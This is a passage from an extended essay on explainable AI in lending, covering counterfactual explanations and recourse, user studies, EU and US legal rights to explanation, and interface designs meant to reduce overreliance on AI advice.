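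The philosopher Joris Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that it is a mistake to explain an AI system's decisions by its reasons, because neither of the two main views of such explanations fits these systems. On the first view, reasons are states that cause or dispose someone to act. But people who act for a reason also take it to count in favour of what they do, and it is unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to that attitude. On the second view, an explanation should make the decision look sensible from the decision-maker's perspective. That requires a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which Graff thinks these models lack.

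Graff recommends treating the explanations as causal instead, and warns that talk of a system's reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on the system too much. Someone who believes that a lending system refused Ana out of concern for her finances might expect it to notice that her new job is more secure, as a concerned person would, but a formula with no input for employment can't take her job into account.

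Zerilli could reply that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is justified whenever it leads to good predictions, whether or not the system has them. Ana's letter is unfaithful whoever is right, because it makes a causal claim, that she would have got the loan without the two credit lines, and anyone with the formula can see that this is false. The dispute matters more for rationales that describe motives, such as concern for Ana's finances. If Graff is right, only the people who designed the formula could have had such a concern.

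## When can people use an explanation to change a decision?

Ana lost a year because the letter about credit lines was false. But a true explanation can also be bad advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes what led to a refusal from how the applicant can improve the chances of approval next time. Learning that a higher income would have led to approval helps explain the refusal, but it often doesn't tell the applicant how to improve those chances.

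### Understand, contest, alter

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter their situation to get a different one, without revealing how the model works inside. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. If the lender has her income wrong, she can contest the decision without checking everything it holds about her, which might run to tens of thousands of items. If the figure is right, she knows whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again.

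To find a counterfactual, an algorithm leaves the model as it is and searches for altered inputs, x′, that are as close as possible to the person's actual inputs, x, but produce the desired output. Wachter and colleagues' algorithm looks for the x′ that minimises this sum:

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises outputs that miss the target, and the algorithm increases λ until the output is close enough. The second part is the distance between the actual and altered inputs:

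d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of (size of the change ÷ typical spread of that input)

They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values and the middle value, so a change counts as smaller if people differ a lot on that input. Adding up the sizes of the changes instead of their squares favours solutions that are easier to read because they alter only a few inputs.

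The choice of distance affects which changes the search proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When they used plain squared distances, the search tended to change grades, because grades have a much shorter scale than exam scores. For students with real grade averages between 2.4 and 3.7, it proposed averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance above, the search left grades unchanged and changed exam scores and, for the black students, race.

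### Three true statements about Ana

Under the bank's original formula, any one of three changes would have got Ana the loan. The nearest change depends on the bank's other applicants. Suppose their incomes have a typical spread of €20,000, and each of the other inputs has a typical spread of 1. A second bank uses the same formula, but its applicants' incomes have a typical spread of only €5,000.

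| Change that would have sufficed | Distance at Ana's bank | Distance at the second bank | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | 0.5 | 2 | Seek a raise or a better-paid job |
| No missed payment | 1 | 1 | Get the entry corrected, if it is wrong |
| No new credit lines | 2 | 2 | Wait until they are over a year old |

Ana's bank would tell her about her income, and the second bank would tell her about the missed payment. Neither distance measures how hard a change would be for her. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise this objection to any scale based only on training data in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The same raise may be easy for one applicant to get and out of reach for another who looks after a sick parent.

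Whoever chooses which statement Ana sees influences what she does next. If she hears only about income, she may spend months working extra shifts when she could have waited instead. She also has no reason to check the missed payment on her record, even if it belongs to another customer. Wachter and colleagues recognised that the nearest counterfactual may not be the most helpful one and recommended giving people several that differ from one another.

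The lender's interests may also affect the choice of explanation. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders decide what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. A lender could tell an applicant what would get her an expensive loan and leave out what would get her a cheaper one. She might then think the expensive rate was the only one available.

### A raise that doesn't help

Suppose the bank adds one point for each year in the applicant's current job and raises the threshold to 7. If Ana has been in her job for two years, she scores 8 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 5. The bank tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income. If she reapplies with that extra income, the decision will depend on how she got it.

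| What Ana does | Her new score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a €10,000 raise from her employer and reapplies | 10 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 7 | Approved |
| Takes a job paying €10,000 more and reapplies at once | 10 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 5 | Refused |
| Takes a job paying €20,000 more and reapplies at once | 12 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 7 | Approved |
| Stays a year at the same pay and opens no credit lines | 8 − 3 − 0 + 3 = 8 | Approved |

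Ana's new job pays exactly the income in the letter, but she loses the two points for her time in the old one. The letter also makes success look harder than it is, because after a year in the same job she wouldn't need a raise.

The letter is still true, because a counterfactual, as Wachter and colleagues define it, assumes that all the other inputs stay the same. They note that a counterfactual may be a less useful guide when a higher income comes from a change of career. They suggest calculating the effect of changing several inputs together, but this requires knowing which inputs will change together.

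Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for actions instead of altered inputs:

Counterfactual: the nearest set of inputs that the model would approve

Causal recourse: the least costly action after which the model would approve the person, given everything the action changes

Their method needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the inputs depend on one another. In one example, a loan applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals, in which the applicant would be approved, are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

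Suppose people in her position put 30% of their salary into savings. The method first uses this equation to predict her savings, which gives $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than expected. It then tests an action, such as raising her salary to $85,000, and recalculates whatever depends on salary. The equation now predicts savings of $25,500, and her extra $2,500 brings them to $28,000. Her total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

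Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on data about German loan applicants. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 people with bad ratings, acting on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than following the method's recommendations with one type of model and 65% more with another.

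These figures are less impressive than they look. If the causal model is right, the action that requires the least effort can never require more than one based on a counterfactual, so the experiment could show only how much effort was saved. Karimi and colleagues also calculated effort from the size of each change relative to the input's range, without asking anyone how hard the changes would be. They estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, although they say their method's main limitation is that it needs the true causal model.

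They reply that anyone who turns a counterfactual into advice makes causal assumptions too, usually that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. This seems right for advice but not for correcting errors. If the bank removes another customer's missed payment from Ana's file, her income and her years in the job stay the same. Wachter and colleagues defend their simpler method partly on this ground, since checking records for mistakes is one of its main uses.

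A causal model of Ana's situation would also need a rule that resets her years in the job to zero when she changes employer. Karimi and colleagues note that taking a better-paid job can change several inputs at once, but they leave such actions to later work. They do distinguish between inputs that nobody can change, such as race, inputs that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, and inputs that people can change directly, such as a bank balance.

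### What the bank doesn't know about her

Barocas and colleagues made the same point shortly before Karimi and colleagues, using the example of a job change. They also list other assumptions people make when they treat these explanations as advice, including that the inputs matter only to the decision at hand. Someone planning to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay just because a lender rewards long employment. An explanation can also do harm by leaving something out. If the bank mentions only income, Ana doesn't know that it also counts her years in the job, so she has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

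Another assumption, that moving towards the target always helps, can be false. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more. An applicant who waits too long could end up worse off than before. A change that falls short of the target can also hurt applicants if the model counts moderate changes against them.

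A bank could give Ana better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans. But collecting these facts would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They compare it with hiring a lawyer. People tell their lawyers private things and let them make decisions, without feeling less autonomous. Unlike a lender, a lawyer must act in the client's interest. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their own decisions.

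Alternatively, the bank could offer several counterfactuals or a tool for trying out changes, and let Ana choose among the options using what she knows about her own life. This seems to respect her autonomy more than guessing what suits her. But outsiders could reconstruct the model from enough examples, so a bank that wants to keep its formula secret will limit how many it provides.

Useful advice can also hide a good reason to object. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the counterfactuals for black law students exposed the network's dependence on race. A method that considers only things people can change would have given the same students advice to get higher exam scores. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations may lead people to believe that the decision depended on things they could control. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is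 not evidence that race was irrelevant. Someone who wants to contest a decision may therefore need to know about the inputs they can't change.

### Models that change, and applicants who game them

Ana's plan to wait a year assumes that the bank will still use the same formula. Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. If a recession leads the bank to raise its threshold from 7 to 9, it will refuse Ana again even if she scores 8 as planned.

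Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for people it has already refused, or agree by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms within a certain time. This would protect Ana, but how well would depend largely on the wording. A promise to lend once she earns €50,000 would cover her even if she changed jobs. The bank would probably prefer to promise a loan only if everything else stays the same, in which case changing jobs would disqualify her again. A promise also transfers risk to the lender, which in a recession might have to make loans it no longer considers safe.

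Another reason for lenders to say little is that applicants may change their inputs without becoming better borrowers. Ana could open her next credit line in her partner's name, which would protect her score without making her more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues regard gaming as a special case of the gap between inputs and actions, in which the applicant changes an input in a different way from the one the lender had in mind.

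It isn't always clear which changes count as gaming. If new credit lines are a sign of money trouble, an applicant who opens none for a year may have shown that she can manage without them, or only hidden the trouble for longer. A raise, by contrast, probably makes it easier for her to repay. Vredenburgh's proposal to explain the causes behind a rule might help here. But criteria can stop working once people know them, as Vaassen noted. The bank would then have to retrain its model, and its earlier advice would be out of date.

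### Planning somebody's second application

Researchers have invented these methods much faster than they have tested them. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, count more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals. They cite a survey of over 100 methods, only 21% of which had been tested on users.

Their own three experiments come close to measuring planning success. Online participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's CV showed four skills, rated from zero to five stars, and the student needed at least three more stars to get the internship. Participants saw an explanation of the refusal, then chose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable. If the student's second application succeeded, the participant earned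 ten cents for a plan that took one semester, five cents for two semesters and one cent for three.

The program that generated the explanations did not account for the timetable, so in some tasks it pointed to courses that would take three semesters when a different choice would have worked in two. Like Ana's job change, the timetable was a fact about the students' lives that was not in the model.

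The first experiment compared a single counterfactual with *reason codes*, a plain list of the skills that had mattered most. Both led to about the same number of successful applications, but when the timetable clashed with the explanation, participants who saw counterfactuals chose slower plans. In the second experiment, showing how much each skill had mattered was no better than the plain list. In the third, participants who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those who saw reason codes, but their plans were still slower when the timetable clashed.

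Participants' comments suggest that a specific recommendation may discourage people from looking for a plan that suits them better. With counterfactuals, most participants focused on getting the student accepted, while with lists of skills they more often considered speed as well. Even so, participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, another case of people preferring explanations that didn't serve them best.

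The researchers created the clash on purpose, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can lead to worse plans but don't show how often this happens. The participants also had an easier task than most applicants, because they knew that each course would add exactly one star and someone else would have to take the courses. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains that more realistic tests are rare because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives.

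Other studies have asked whether people want the changes that algorithms recommend. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), a study with 362 participants, people's acceptance of a recommendation did not correlate with its distance from their current situation. They were most willing to act on the smallest change, but beyond that, distance made no difference. If this holds more widely, much of the work on shortening that distance is wasted. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instead uses simulated loan applications to learn how much weight each person gives to different changes.

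*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs, especially after a refusal, and that they prefer plans tailored to them. It adds that counterfactuals that don't fit the user's needs may be worse than such lists, as Upadhyay and colleagues found.

People seem willing to keep trying when they can. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes a loan game in which 713 people could improve their qualifications and apply again. In one version with a fair model, participants made an average of 4.86 attempts to improve over seven rounds. But persistence in a game is weak evidence that people like Ana would persist, because one attempt may take them a year.

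### Explanation without control

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses an argument by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien that recourse is valuable because it gives people options. They rely on the capability approach in ethics, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. On this view, telling Ana that she needs €10,000 more does little for her if she has no way to earn it.

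Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, propose judging explanations by the actions users can take in response. They drew on 11 surveys of explainable AI and found ten kinds of information explanations can provide. But they found only seven distinct things users could do within a system's interface, such as asking for more information, and six outside it, such as turning to another person for help. Most of the other responses were changes in what users understood or believed.

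*Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) describes agency as a process in which a person thinks ahead, acts and observes the result. An explanation can improve the thinking, but it is only one of several possible first steps, and Adenuga and Dodge recommend combining it with controls that let people make meaningful changes. In their example, a ride-hailing app lets drivers veto passengers. Telling a passenger that three drivers have rejected her doesn't get her a car. Adenuga and Dodge ask why a system should explain anything if it offers no satisfying action, though they think an explanation becomes more important the longer she waits. Knowing about the rejections could at least help her decide to stop waiting and take a bus.

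Controls can also be fake. Adenuga and Dodge cite a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Adenuga and Dodge would allow fake controls only where little is at stake and users also have some real control.

One hopeful example of people acting together comes from Shipt, a grocery delivery company that replaced a pay formula its workers understood with an opaque algorithm. Workers sent screenshots of their payment histories to an independent tool, which combined them and showed how their pay had changed. Refused loan applicants could similarly pool their letters and might work out that the bank penalises new credit lines. They could then object to the rule together, but the bank would still decide whether to change it.

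## What explanation does the law entitle people to?

The law may require Ana's bank to explain its decision, though the bank would rather keep its formula secret. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a machine makes alone, and the AI Act of 2024 also covers some decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. In the United States, a much older rule requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

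### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under broad exceptions, a company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, cited in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), calls this "a right to an opportunity to be heard". Article 15(1)(h) also lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

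Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an Austrian woman identified as CK, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does.

A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her as a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score, and that the company had infringed the GDPR.

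The decision became final, but CK still didn't get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had disclosed nothing more. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

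The court in Vienna had good reason to want such a check, because the information the company had given CK showed that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The court asked the CJEU what she was entitled to know.

### "Actually applied"

The CJEU held that someone in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the company's system is complicated.

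The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. The letter that gave Ana's credit lines as the reason when the bank had really used her postcode would break this rule, however plausible she found it. Similarly, the CJEU said that if the company's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

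Merely providing an algorithm or another complex formula is not enough either, nor is describing every step in detail. The CJEU ruled out both because the main purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the reasons for it. Ana's bank could explain its three-part formula in a few sentences. A bank with a large neural network would have to simplify, and the judgment doesn't specify how much it can leave out before the explanation stops being faithful.

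The CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. Such an explanation can be faithful even for a very complicated model, because the bank can run the model on altered data and report what happens. But the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, and a single counterfactual may mention only some of them, so it would probably not be enough. The court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than this part of the judgment by stating that she must also understand how the company used her data.

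*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to be cautious about the court's suggestion. It proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how a model behaves unless it comes with a range of cases in which it still holds. In one of its examples, an applicant who saves more will get a loan, but only if she doesn't also open a checking account. If the bank left out the second condition, its explanation would be accurate for one altered application but would give her little guidance on what to do.

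The CJEU also limited what companies can keep secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret.

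The judgment entitles CK to a faithful explanation, but not to the expert's list of other scores, which she could have used to check it. Under this arrangement, an authority or court that sees the disputed material can check the explanation for her. But most people who receive a false explanation will have no reason to ask for this check. CK had an unusually obvious clue, because the company told her that her credit was good after it had helped to get her refused.

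### When a loan officer makes the decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not apply if the loan officer reads Ana's score and signs the refusal herself, because the decision would not be fully automated. But the CJEU held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Ana would therefore keep her rights if the officer merely approved whatever the system recommended, but she might lose them if the officer weighed the score against the rest of her file.

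Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these cases. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, whether or not a person took part. These systems are listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits. A person is entitled to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system has to provide them, so Ana would ask her bank, not the company that wrote its software.

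It is unclear how much detail "main elements of the decision" requires. If the officer tells Ana that she refused the loan because Ana's score was low, she has described the system's role and her own main reason. Ana would still not know why her score was low, and the officer might not know either. Since CK's case, the GDPR has required an explanation of the principles actually applied, but it is not settled whether Article 86 does too.

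Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke asks what this leaves for Article 86 to cover now that the GDPR gives people a right to have specific automated decisions explained. Most clearly, it leaves decisions in which a person plays a real part. Those are common, so Article 86 could matter a good deal, although AlgoSoc warned in 2024 that its practical effect might be limited because the GDPR overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems.

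Other parts of the Act give the loan officer some help. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article gives the officer a personal right to an explanation of a particular score.

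### Has the AI Act's right begun?

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. For credit, hiring and the other uses in Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the amendment delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had given the same date for Article 86 before the amendment.

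But Ana may not be able to use the right yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Her bank could argue that its system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could easily have delayed the right if they had wanted to. The amended text doesn't make clear who is correct.

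Another provision could cause a much longer delay. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this gives companies a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline. The exemption refers to the whole Act, so it seems to include Article 86. If it does, Ana's bank could keep its present formula for years without owing her an explanation under the Act, though she would still have her rights under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

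### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If Ana lived in the United States, she would have the same rights whether a machine or a person had refused her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score high enough.

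The official commentary on Regulation B also requires something close to the faithfulness the CJEU demands. The lender must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason for its decision, even if the applicant won't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

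A lender that uses a scoring system has some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary accepts two methods for finding them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages at Ana's bank are as follows.

| | Ana's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
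|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| New credit lines | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Under the first method, Ana falls furthest short on missed payments and her income is not a reason, while under the second, income is the main reason. Both notices would be lawful and would describe the same formula correctly, but Ana would respond to the first by checking her payment record and to the second by looking for a better-paid job. SHAP has the same problem, because its explanations depend on which applicant is used as the reference.

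Lenders still have this duty when they use AI. FedFin's *CFPB Demands Adverse-Action Notices No Matter AI Opacity* (2022) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, had issued a circular requiring lenders to state their reasons even when they use "black-box" models. The agency can withdraw the circular because it is guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

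In 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B, effective 21 July, in a way that makes the notices less useful. The new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a credit policy could be discriminatory because of its effects on a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This is one of three main changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), none of which concerns the notices themselves. If a notice told Ana that her postcode had counted against her, she could no longer use the effects test to argue that the bank's use of postcodes unfairly burdened an ethnic minority. She would have to show that the bank was treating people differently because of their ethnicity, which a list of reasons will rarely prove. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer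 group, argues that the changes gut the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

### Can explanation methods deliver what the law promises?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and the legal scholar Glenn Cohen argue that lawmakers ask for the real reasons behind a decision but usually get a post-hoc account of what the system might have been doing. They think such accounts often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support moral and legal judgments such as blame. They would prefer lawmakers to choose openly between a model people can understand and an opaque one that may be more accurate.

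Their argument is strong against methods that approximate the model, and weaker against a counterfactual the bank found by running the actual model. It also fits the CJEU's judgment well. If a company must explain the principles it actually applied, and can't use complexity as an excuse, an approximation that gets those principles wrong doesn't meet the legal standard. A bank with no better explanation might have to use a simpler model. The CJEU didn't draw this conclusion, and a national court might accept a rough explanation instead, which would mean approving the bait and switch.

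In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Hofit Wasserman-Rozen, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Niva Elkin-Koren identify four functions of the legal requirement to give reasons: improving decisions, allowing due process, respecting human agency and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that the explanations XAI produces are poorly suited to these functions.

The first function shows the difference most clearly. A loan officer who has to write down why she is refusing Ana may notice that her reason is bad and change her mind. A program that generates an explanation after the score is calculated doesn't reconsider the score. The officer might still reconsider it when she reads the explanation, but the experiments on AI advice suggest that she often won't notice a mistake. Due process is a more promising function, because even an automatically generated list of reasons can show Ana what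 to dispute. Authority is probably the easiest function to serve and the most worrying, because the letter about Ana's "liquidity profile" could make the bank seem authoritative without telling her anything.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also finds the current methods inadequate, using credit scoring as its example. It argues for interpreting "explanation" broadly in law and for AI whose decisions an institution can justify. Under a duty to justify, Ana's bank would have to defend considering her postcode at all. She would still need the CJEU's standard to stop the bank from defending a rule it hadn't used.

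### What people have gained from these rights

The title of *A Procedural Sedative*, an article on the GDPR's right to an explanation, suggests another worry, that a legal procedure might calm people without giving them power over the result. The GDPR lets Ana state her view and contest a refusal, but it doesn't specify when the bank must reverse its decision. An employee could listen politely, look at the same score and refuse her again. CK's experience supports this worry. She won in 2019 but was still in court in 2025 to establish what that win entitled her to. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

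Yet the same article calls the right one of the most important remedies people have for contesting AI, because understanding how a system works is arguably the first step towards holding anyone accountable. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC likewise considers the AI Act's right essential for enforcement and redress. Even a poor explanation can help, because once a company has to commit itself to one, other people can compare it with what the company did. The explanation CK received was so inconsistent with her refusal that it gave the Vienna court a reason to suspect the company's account.

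People do use this right, and *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* examines cases they have brought before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. In one well-known case, drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud went to court in Amsterdam. The court of appeal ruled in 2023 that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic, and that Uber had to explain them. Such cases show that people can win explanations, including by acting together, but not how often an explanation gets a decision reversed. The case law leaves out people who give up, as well as those who resolve the problem directly, for example when a bank corrects its mistake after one letter.

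There is better evidence that people can correct errors once they see their own records. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with researchers' help. About 26% found at least one error that might have mattered, and 21% got a report changed by disputing it. About 5% moved into a better credit-risk category as a result, which could make a loan cheaper. Access to their files and a way to dispute the contents helped them, so the study doesn't show that explanations of decisions have the same effect. Participants also got more help than refused applicants normally get. But US lenders that refuse someone because of a credit report must tell the applicant which agency supplied it and that a free copy is available. If the notice also lists missed payments as a reason, the applicant knows which entry to check first.

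## Which designs help users judge for themselves?

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of overreliance, but it leaves designers to work out how. Most explainable systems give an answer and then reasons to accept it. Researchers have tried making users think before they see the answer, giving them evidence instead of an argument for the answer, and warning them about the system. These designs aim to help users tell right advice from wrong advice. A design that only makes users warier will also lead them to reject helpful advice.

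### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis, so that they don't just go with their first impression. Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carb one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

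In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

| | Right choice, all meals | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
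|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Ordinary designs | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people chose correctly more than three times as often with designs that forced them to think as with ordinary designs, but still much less often than people with no AI did on the same meals. The forcing designs also didn't improve overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones. This loss was smaller than the gain on the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two nearly cancelled out.

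People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, but how unequal the benefits were depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only these people became significantly better at the whole task of choosing both ingredients. But they improved by 21 percentage points at spotting the ingredient to remove, and everyone else improved by 17.

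The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than waiting half a minute. Later tests of committing first have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people were about equally accurate whether they decided before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. It also cites studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were.

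Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures that have improved appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for it. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, all participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, but they could still hardly tell good advice from bad. Answering first gives users an opinion to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't show them which is better.

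### Asking instead of telling

An AI system can also put its explanation as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether the reasoning in statements about divisive social issues was logically valid. One statement, reproduced in Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*, claimed that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill in Britain would mean that no other government action could succeed.

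In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who received such questions were better at recognising flawed reasoning than people who received either no feedback or ordinary explanations from an AI that was always correct. This result is surprisingly strong, since the people given explanations could have done perfectly by believing everything they read. The questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

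The improvement was in spotting invalid arguments, so it may partly reflect greater suspicion. A question like the one about Britain also strongly suggests its answer. Someone trying to mislead people could ask leading questions about sound arguments, and the experiment doesn't show how well people would resist them. A question can also draw attention away from other problems. For example, the statement had a false premise as well as faulty logic, because the bill had become the Equality Act, which was still in force when the study came out.

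*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts the choice a person is likely to make and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. For example, if a loan officer seemed likely to approve Emil's loan because of his income, the system could point out that his employer is about to close. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to decide on their own more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The method depends on guessing the user's view correctly, because an officer who already knew about the closure would learn nothing from being told about it.

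### Evidence for every option

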